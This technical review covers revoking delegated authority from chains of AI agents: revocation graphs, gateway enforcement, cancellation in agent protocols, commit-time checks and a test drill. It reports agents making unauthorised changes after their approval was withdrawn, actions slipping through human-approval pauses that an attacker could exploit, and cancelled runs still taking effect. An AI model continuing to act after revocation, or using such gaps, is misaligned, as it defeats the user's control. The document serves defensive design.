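*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) argues that fixed limits make systems less secure. Suppose the flight agent has reached the limit and needs help from software it only partly trusts. It can't create a narrower token, so it might share its own. The other software then has more authority than it needs, and nobody can tell which of the two made a call.

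Sharing a token also makes revocation harder, since nobody can cancel the token for one holder without cancelling it for the other. Karp suggests asking people not to delegate further, and recording the reason when they do. That seems too weak for payments, where an agent under an attacker's control would ignore the request. A reasonable compromise is for the issuer to ask Ana for approval when a delegation chain reaches the limit, so that an honest agent has an alternative to sharing its token.

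### Agents with more than one parent

Kumar's and Sweeney's cascades assume that each grant or token has one parent. But the same agent can receive authority from several places. Suppose Ana also has a conference agent, which arranges her work trips and has hired the same flight agent:

```text
Ana --> booking agent -----+
                           +--> flight agent --> payment agent
Ana --> conference agent --+
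```

If the booking agent no longer needs flights, it can withdraw its link to the flight agent. A tree cascade, which revokes the agent at the end of the link and everything below it, would stop the flight and payment agents even though the conference agent still needs them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, here Ana. Withdrawing a link revokes exactly those agents whose every path used that link:

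T(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

*G* is the graph of all the agents and links, and *e* is the withdrawn link. reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path from Ana, and the backslash means "without". The formula takes the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and leaves out those that still have one. For Ana's four agents, it gives:

| Withdrawn | Agents that still have a path | Agents to revoke |
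|---|---|---|
| Booking → flight | All four | None |
| Conference → flight | All four | None |
| Both of these links | Booking, conference | Flight, payment |
| Ana → booking | Conference, flight, payment | Booking |

The third row shows why an issuer must consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If it calculates the effect of each one separately from the original graph, it finds no agents to revoke either time, even though the flight and payment agents have no path left once both links are gone. Liu and colleagues tested this separate calculation on about 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs. It missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and as many as five in a single set.

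The correct calculation is short:

```python
def reach(roots, links):
    found, todo = set(roots), list(roots)
    while todo:
        agent = todo.pop()
        for parent, child in links:
            if parent == agent and child not in found:
                found.add(child)
                todo.append(child)
    return found

def to_revoke(roots, links, withdrawn):
    return reach(roots, links) - reach(roots, links - withdrawn)
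```

`links` and `withdrawn` are sets of parent-child pairs. The issuer can pass in several withdrawn links at once, or handle them one at a time as long as it deletes each link from the graph before considering the next.

The formula determines which agents keep some authority, not which tokens remain valid. The flight agent can keep working for the conference agent, but the issuer should cancel the token that the flight agent received through the booking agent. Otherwise, the flight agent could continue to spend the 300 euros meant for Lisbon. The issuer should also apply the formula to each permission separately, because a path that allows the flight agent to search for flights doesn't entitle it to pay for them.

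### How the rule performed in agent workflows

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent systems. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces (records of which agent called which). In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in eight, agents were shared across organisations.

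They then replayed the traces and withdrew individual links. In 320 cases, the agent at the end of the link had another parent. In all of these, their rule kept the agent working, whereas a tree cascade revoked it.

That perfect score follows from the definitions, because Liu and colleagues selected cases in which another path existed. The repeats add little because they were deterministic, so the 320 cases probably represent about 16 different withdrawals. The share of workflows with multiple parents is more informative, although Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of these had a step with more than one parent. This gives some independent support, but it is indirect because the graphs show the order of steps in a program, not grants of authority.

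A cascade confined to one organisation did worse on security because it left agents with authority they should have lost. In a wider test of 1,960 withdrawals, 880 should have revoked an agent in another organisation, and the confined cascade missed agents in all 880. In Ana's chain, the booking agent's company would cancel its own records while the other company's flight agent kept working. Stopping a shared agent by mistake interrupts legitimate work but doesn't leave any agent with excess authority.

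The calculation takes only about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, but it is harder to give a service in another organisation evidence that the result is right. Under VERA, the parent's organisation signs each link, and the child's organisation signs a complete list of the links its agent has accepted. Without that list, a dishonest issuer could hide the link from the conference agent and make the flight agent look cut off. In a test of this attack, the checking software rejected all 40 forged results.

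The evidence reveals a good deal about which agents delegate to which others, since it was about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph. Checking it took almost half a second for 2,000 agents, but a service does this once per revocation, not on every call. VERA doesn't cover how a service learns of a revocation, so it also needs a status list or revocation notices.

### When to revoke the agent instead of the link

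Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the flight agent. If the booking agent withdraws its link, the flight agent keeps working under the formula because it still has a path through the conference agent. This is the wrong result, since the attacker can misuse authority from either parent. The issuer should revoke the flight agent itself, including all the authority it received, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues accept that this broader revocation suits cases such as a stolen key.

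| What happened | What to withdraw | What happens to the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cancels the Lisbon trip | Her link to the booking agent | It keeps its conference work |
| The booking agent decides to use trains | Its link to the flight agent | It keeps its conference work |
| An attacker controls the flight agent | The flight agent itself | It stops for everyone |
| An attacker controls Ana's account | All of Ana's grants | It stops for Ana but not for other users |

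The second case is easy to overlook because nobody has asked for a revocation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent changes plans. The program around the booking agent should therefore withdraw the link as part of changing the plan. Otherwise, Ana could end up with both a train ticket and a flight.

The formula also gives the wrong answer when an agent needs approval from more than one parent. If both Ana and her employer must authorise a payment, the payment agent should stop as soon as either withdraws approval, even though a path from the other remains. Liu and colleagues exclude such policies, which need a different formula.

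### Renewing tokens down the chain

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (September 2026) considers revocation in a similar chain. In its example, a coordinating agent with a $5,000 travel budget lets a flight agent hold tickets worth up to $1,500, but not pay for them. If the user changes the plan, the coordinator revokes the other agents' tokens and issues new ones. It waits until the user has approved the final plan before issuing tokens that allow payment. This would suit Ana's agents, because there is much less to undo if a token is revoked before the reservation is paid for.

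The proposal also lists three ways for a service to find out that someone has revoked part of a chain. In one, each token refers to its parent and the service checks every token back to the user. This makes it possible to revoke any branch, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. If each check takes 100 milliseconds and the service does them one at a time, checking the payment agent's three tokens adds 300 milliseconds to a call. A token that lists all its ancestors, as a Biscuit does, would let the service check them at the same time.

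Another option is a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents all the valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the token or one of its ancestors. This keeps the published data small, but the cryptography is complex to manage, according to the proposal itself.

The simplest option is short expiry, with a lifetime of about five minutes for every token. The proposal doesn't specify who renews a sub-agent's token. If each parent does, the delays can add up:

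| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Ana revokes the grant just after the booking agent has renewed its token |
| 10:04:59 | The booking agent gives the flight agent a new five-minute token |
| 10:09:58 | The flight agent gives the payment agent a new five-minute token |
| 10:14:58 | The payment agent's token expires |

The payment agent keeps its access for almost 15 minutes, and each further agent in the chain could add nearly five more. Kumar's rule that a derived token can't outlast its parent's token prevents this, because the new tokens would all expire with the booking agent's at 10:05:00.

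Under this rule, agents must renew from the top down. If the booking agent waits until its own token has ten seconds left, it can give the flight agent only ten seconds of authority. Each parent should renew well before expiry, for example after two and a half minutes, and then immediately renew its children's tokens. If the booking agent crashes, its descendants will lose their authority within five minutes even though nobody has revoked it. That is usually acceptable for Ana's bookings, but agents in a chain that has to survive such a crash should renew directly with the issuer, which can check every grant above an agent before issuing it a new token.

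## Confirming that a revoked agent can no longer act

When Ana revokes the grant on Wednesday at 10:00, the issuer can confirm within a second that it has recorded the change. Like the 200 response to a revocation request, this confirmation shows very little about what her agents can still do. To find out whether they can still read her calendar or spend her money, someone has to check the services where they act, including any work those services accepted before 10:00.

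### Six stages from the record to the result

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. They assume that the agent's calls pass through gateways, and that a receiver collects revocation notices and forwards them to the gateways it is responsible for.

| Stage | What has happened | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer's database lists `grant-58` as revoked |
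| C1 | The issuer has queued a signed notice | The notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The booking company replies with a 202 |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The notice is in the booking company's database |
| C4 | Every gateway has saved the refusal and returned a receipt | Each gateway confirms that it now refuses `grant-58` |
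| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | The booking records show no new payments by the agent |

Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if it has reached C0 and every gateway has reached C4 and C5. The stages in between help an operator find where a notice got stuck.

The proof that evidence up to C3 can't show completion compares two cases. In the first, the receiver stores the notice and forwards it to every gateway, and all of them refuse the agent. In the second, the receiver stores the same notice but can't reach one gateway, which lets a payment through. The evidence up to C3 is identical, so any rule based on it must give the same answer in both cases. "Complete" is wrong in the second case, and "not complete" is wrong in the first.

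The proof doesn't apply if the designer can rely on another safeguard, such as gateways that refuse all calls when they lose contact with their receiver. Ana's five-minute tokens are a slower one, because they expire by 10:05 even if no notice arrives.

Receipts from all the gateways aren't enough either, because a gateway might save a refusal that doesn't match the agent's token, or the agent might have a route around the gateway. Liu and colleagues tested eight cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, and a rule that stopped at C4 was wrong in five. Because Liu and colleagues chose the cases, these counts show which mistakes are possible, not how common they are.

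### A notice that never reached half the gateways

The main experiment used 16 cloud servers. Eight were gateways, and two receivers handled four gateways each. Keycloak issued the authority and sent CAEP notices to both receivers. The remaining servers included those running the services where the calls took effect, the program that sent the calls, and the program that introduced the fault.

In each phase of the experiment, the software started a login session, ended it, waited for the notices and then sent 225 calls. Each call tried to create a file or a database row. Liu and colleagues counted the files and rows directly, so the result didn't depend on what the gateways reported.

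| Phase | What receiver B could do | Calls that took effect in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Store the notice and forward it to its gateways | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Store the notice but not forward it | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Forward the notice again | 0 of 225 |

They ran 30 blocks of these three phases, then repeated all 30 on a separate set of servers. Every block gave the same counts. During the fault, receiver B still acknowledged and stored each notice, so Keycloak's record of a successful delivery was accurate, but it did not cover the gateways.

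The experiment's layout determined the share of 112 in 225 in advance, because receiver B's gateways handled exactly 112 of the calls. The result therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. The 60 identical blocks are also much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, although the recovery phases show that the blocked path caused the failure.

The issuer won't resend a notice that receiver B has acknowledged, so B should keep trying each gateway until it gets a receipt. If a receipt is missing, the issuer should treat the revocation as unfinished.

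### A live agent after revocation

A list of prepared calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten file and database tasks to a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They revoked its access after its first tool call, before it saw the result. The agent did each task twice under each condition:

| | Normal enforcement | Notice stored but not enforced |
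|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls that the gateway allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer than two further calls per run on average when the gateways refused it, and about 19 when nothing did. Enforcement partly explains this difference, so it is more useful to compare the number of changes the agent made, which was 145 without enforcement and none with it.

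In three of the runs with normal enforcement, the agent made no further calls, so those runs don't show whether the gateways would have refused it. Ana has the same problem if her agent stops making calls at 10:00, because it may have finished its work.

The software that checked these runs uses a list of gateways and a time period, both fixed in advance. Its verdict can be "complete", "partial enforcement", "indeterminate evidence" or "violated". "Complete" applies only to the listed gateways during that period. If a payment goes through at 10:01 and the missing receipt arrives at 10:02, the verdict stays "violated".

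### Work that services have already accepted

Even if every gateway refuses the agent's new calls, a service may still act on an old one. At 09:58, Ana's agent might have asked the booking service to buy a concert ticket when sales open at noon. The booking service can buy the ticket without another call from the agent, and it may not check the token again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what different kinds of services would have to prove before anyone could treat such work as closed. Applied to Ana's agents, their requirements look like this:

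| What remains | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A hotel payment is waiting to run | The queue refuses new jobs under the old grant and gives a final result for each job it had accepted |
| Scheduled task | The service will buy a ticket at noon | The service has disabled the schedule and accounted for anything it had started |
| Reservation | An airline is holding a seat that the agent can buy | The airline checks the grant before selling the seat, and reports whether a sale took place |
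| Derived credential | The agent has exchanged its token for a login session | The service has ended the session and cancelled any credentials that came from it |
| Task given to another agent | The flight agent is comparing fares | The task and its subtasks have ended, and the services they use refuse late actions |

A derived credential is especially easy to miss if a different company issued it, such as an API key that the agent created in Ana's account at the booking service. The booking service should record which grant the agent used to create each key, so that it can cancel those keys too.

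### Cancelling a task is only a request

The two main agent protocols don't guarantee that cancelling a task will stop work in progress.

MCP has an extension for long-running calls, in which the server returns a task identifier and the client checks back later. The client cancels a task by sending a `tasks/cancel` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge this request but adds that it "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still finish as `completed`.

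The acknowledgement contains no task status. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, gives an example in which the client has to send a separate `tasks/get` request to see that the task is `cancelled`. The November 2025 version of MCP returned the status with the cancellation response. The current version also lets the client delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request. Ana's software should keep the record because it needs the task identifier to check what happened.

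For an ordinary call without a task, the client can send a notification asking the server to stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes this feature as optional.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers give each other tasks. Ana's booking agent might use it to give the flight agent a task. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for an A2A client library, says that the server will try to cancel a task but may not succeed, because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its own A2A cancellation request, tells clients to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates is weak evidence that the agent has stopped, since it could still be buying a ticket without reporting it.

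Zhu and Wang regard cooperative cancellation as necessary for remote work, but they treat the acknowledgement as only one piece of evidence that the work has stopped, not as proof. If the flight agent has already sent an order to an airline, the agent's server can't guarantee that the airline won't fill it.

### Measured failures of "stop"

Stopping the agent's own program can fail too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used fixed programs instead of AI models, so the results depended only on the frameworks.

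In all six frameworks, a tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. Cancelling the run stopped the code waiting for the tool but not the tool itself. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when the tool used Python's asynchronous functions instead. A designer has to test each tool, because the same "stop" button may work for a calendar search and fail for a payment.

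*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar fault in the program around an agent. When a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the program immediately reported "aborted before completion". In all three trials, the command still ran to the end and had its full effect.

Pausing an agent for human approval can similarly fail to stop it from acting. If a model requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, the other can run during the pause. Khan found this in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. With live models, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate probably overstates the everyday risk, because on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. But if Ana pauses her agent because she suspects a prompt injection, an attacker may have arranged the actions so that one runs during the pause.

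Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. After someone cancels a run, the gate rejects anything the run submits, even if the framework has failed to stop the run. In tests, the gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if no action can bypass it.

### Checking authority as the action takes effect

The booking service already checks the token's status just before each payment. That leaves a small gap:

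| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59:59.980 | The booking service asks the issuer, which confirms that the grant is active |
| 10:00:00.000 | Ana revokes the grant |
| 10:00:00.030 | The booking service makes the payment |

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes closing this gap by checking authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the action final. Programmers call the moment when an action becomes final its commit. If the booking service keeps its own record of grants, it can use a database transaction:

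```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT state FROM grants WHERE id = 'grant-58' FOR UPDATE;
-- If the state is not 'active', undo the transaction and stop.
INSERT INTO payments (grant_id, amount_eur) VALUES ('grant-58', 120);
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the grant's row until the transaction ends. A revocation has to change the same row, so it comes either before the check or after the service has recorded the payment. The service must then send the card company only payments from this table.

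The issuer and the booking service usually have separate databases, and one transaction can't easily cover both. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the issuer create a single-use permit for one exact action, such as paying 120 euros to a named hotel. The booking service uses up the permit in the same transaction that records the payment. The permit can still work after a revocation until it expires, so its lifetime should be very short. In a test with 16 programs working at once on separate items, at least 99.69% of the actions finished within a 300-millisecond limit. The added checks took less than a millisecond on average.

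A revoked action can look like a success if the service doesn't check the grant at commit. In one experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and prepared to publish the result, and Santos-Grueiro revoked their approval to publish just before they tried. When the publishing service checked only that the files were current, all 12 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through, and the code passed its tests. When the service also checked the grant, it refused all 12.

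A separate test with LangChain, another agent framework, produced 28 unauthorised writes. LangChain showed the model the current state, waited for approval and then carried out the write without checking the state again. The model could not react because the state changed after its last turn. A check at the moment of writing stopped all 28 writes.

It might seem simpler to tell the agent that it has lost its authority. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change after someone withdrew the approval or one of its conditions changed:

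| Model | No signal | Notice sent to the agent | Agent could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Notices helped every model, and the three strongest nearly always obeyed them. A status tool helped much less, mainly because most models often didn't use it. Ana's software should notify the agent, since this prevents pointless calls, but a notice can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the write before the notice could reach it.

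### Showing that nothing remains under one grant

Checks at commit prevent late actions at one service. Zhu and Wang's "root-scoped quiescence" extends this to all the services that a grant can reach. The root is the original grant, here `grant-58`, and quiescence means that nothing can take effect under it any longer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Close the grant at the issuer. The issuer retires the grant's current version and creates no new authority from it. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already travelling between them.
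2. Find the work that depends on the grant. As in VERA, the flight agent's work for Ana's conference agent can continue. A job that was using `grant-58` can switch to another current grant only if a service authorises the same job again under that grant.
3. Set up a barrier at each service. From that moment, the service refuses to commit anything under the old grant. It may have accepted a payment after Ana revoked the grant but before its barrier was in place, and it must produce a receipt for each such payment.
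4. Account for every job and message. Each message has its own identifier, and the records must show whether the recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired.
5. Collect a signed report from each service, covering its barrier, its remaining jobs and the messages it sent or received.
6. Combine the reports and reach a verdict.

The message records in step 4 are needed to detect an order that is still on its way from the booking service to the airline. At that moment, the booking service can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the airline that it has received nothing, even though Ana is about to pay for a ticket.

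The procedure has three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a barrier, and the records account for all the work and messages | The airline refused the last order, and no jobs remain |
| Not-Quiescent | There is evidence that something can still happen or has wrongly happened | A hotel payment is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory | The airline hasn't answered |

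Waiting alone doesn't change the verdict from "Indeterminate" to "Quiescent". If the airline never answers, Ana never gets a positive verdict, which is frustrating but correct, because the airline could have made a sale without answering. Even a positive verdict doesn't reverse any payment accepted before the barriers were in place.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases, and all of them came out as expected:

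| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged, but nothing else done | 2 | A late action took effect |
| Grant closed at the issuer, but no barrier at the service | 1 | A late action took effect; Not-Quiescent |
| Grant closed and barrier in place | 2 | The service refused the same action; Quiescent |
| Service restarted, or a process held old data | 2 | The barrier still worked; Quiescent |
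| Job moved to another valid grant | 1 | The job continued; Quiescent |
| Actions accepted before the barrier | 1 | Quiescent once each had a receipt |
| Job still open, or message still travelling | 2 | Not-Quiescent |
| Service couldn't supply evidence, or had no barrier | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Conflicting or invalid records | 4 | The software rejected them |

The first three rows are the most informative because the same kind of action had already been scheduled in each case, and only the barrier stopped it. But all 17 cases ran on one local system with harmless records in place of real bookings, so they test the procedure's logic, not its use across companies.

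The procedure also assumes that the list in step 1 contains every path by which the grant could cause an action. If Ana's agent had opened an account with a car-hire company that nobody registered, the verdict could be "Quiescent" while the company continued to charge her. The most practical way to meet this assumption is to limit which services the agent can reach. If all its calls pass through one gateway and its tokens name only a few services, the issuer has a realistic chance of listing every path.

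### A revocation drill for Ana's agent

Few booking companies are likely to provide such signed reports soon. A drill with test accounts is a reasonable substitute and can find most of the faults described above. Suppose a tester checks the design from the earlier sections. The calendar service receives push notices within two seconds, the booking service checks with the issuer before each payment, and both accept five-minute tokens.

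The tester prepares the drill shortly before 10:00:

1. List every issuer, service, gateway, queue and agent that can act under `grant-58`, including the flight and payment agents.
2. Make one calendar read and one refundable test booking by each route. If these don't work, a later refusal proves nothing.
3. Save copies of the refresh token and of each agent's access token. The access tokens should be new at 09:59:30, so that they remain valid until 10:04:30.
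4. Leave some work behind: a booking queued for 10:03, another scheduled for 10:10, a held seat, and a login session that the agent opened with its token.
5. Start Ana's grocery agent, which has a separate grant and should be unaffected.

At 10:00:00, the tester revokes `grant-58` and every grant derived from it. The tester also asks the services to cancel the queued and scheduled bookings, release the seat, end the login session and cancel any running tasks. Then the probes begin:

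| Time | Probe | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:00:00 | Renew with the refresh token, and exchange each access token for a new one | The issuer refuses |
| From 10:00:00 | Attempt a payment with each access token and with the login session | The booking service refuses |
| From 10:00:02 | Read the calendar with each access token | The calendar service refuses |
| 10:03 | Wait for the queued booking | No booking appears |
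| 10:04 | Try to buy the held seat | The airline refuses |
| 10:10 | Wait for the scheduled booking | No booking appears |
| Throughout | Use the grocery agent and Ana's own login | Both work normally |

The tester should send these probes directly, because the agent might stop by itself and leave the services untested. The access-token probes must finish before 10:04:30. After that, a refusal may show only that the token has expired.

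Each machine behind a service needs its own probe, sent directly to it. Suppose the calendar service spreads requests at random over 20 machines, and one of them did not receive the revocation notice. A single probe sent through the service has only a 5% chance of reaching that machine, and the tester would need 59 probes for a 95% chance.

The payment check needs a separate round with a new grant. The tester pauses the booking service after its status check, revokes the grant, and then lets the service continue. If the payment goes through, the service isn't checking authority when it commits the payment. If the service uses single-use permits, the tester should keep it paused until the permit has expired.

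For each gateway and service, the tester records:

- when the issuer recorded the revocation
- when the gateway or service confirmed that it had applied it
- the time and result of every probe, and which machine answered
- the last probe that succeeded, which gives the measured exposure window
- every payment, booking and calendar read from 10:00 to 10:15, taken from the services' own records

The clocks have to agree closely for these times to be useful. Liu and colleagues kept theirs within 10 milliseconds of each other. The tester needs the services' records because an agent can receive an error message even though its payment went through. Reading a calendar doesn't change it, so the tester has to look for calendar reads in the access log.

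| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any probe succeeds after its time limit | Failure, even if the next one is refused |
| A booking or payment appears that no service had accepted before 10:00 | Failure |
| The queued or scheduled booking goes ahead | Failure |
| The grocery agent or Ana's own login stops working | Failure, because the revocation was too broad |
| A receipt or log is missing, or a machine can't be reached | Inconclusive, so the tester repeats the drill |
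| A payment that was final before 10:00 shows up on the card later | Not a failure, if the records confirm the time |
| Every probe gets the required result, and the records are complete | Pass for the listed services and the period tested |

Finally, the tester should block the connection between one receiver and one of its gateways, then repeat the drill. The drill should report a failure at that gateway until the old tokens expire. If it still reports a pass, it is probably relying on the receiver's acknowledgement, and its earlier passes can't be trusted either.
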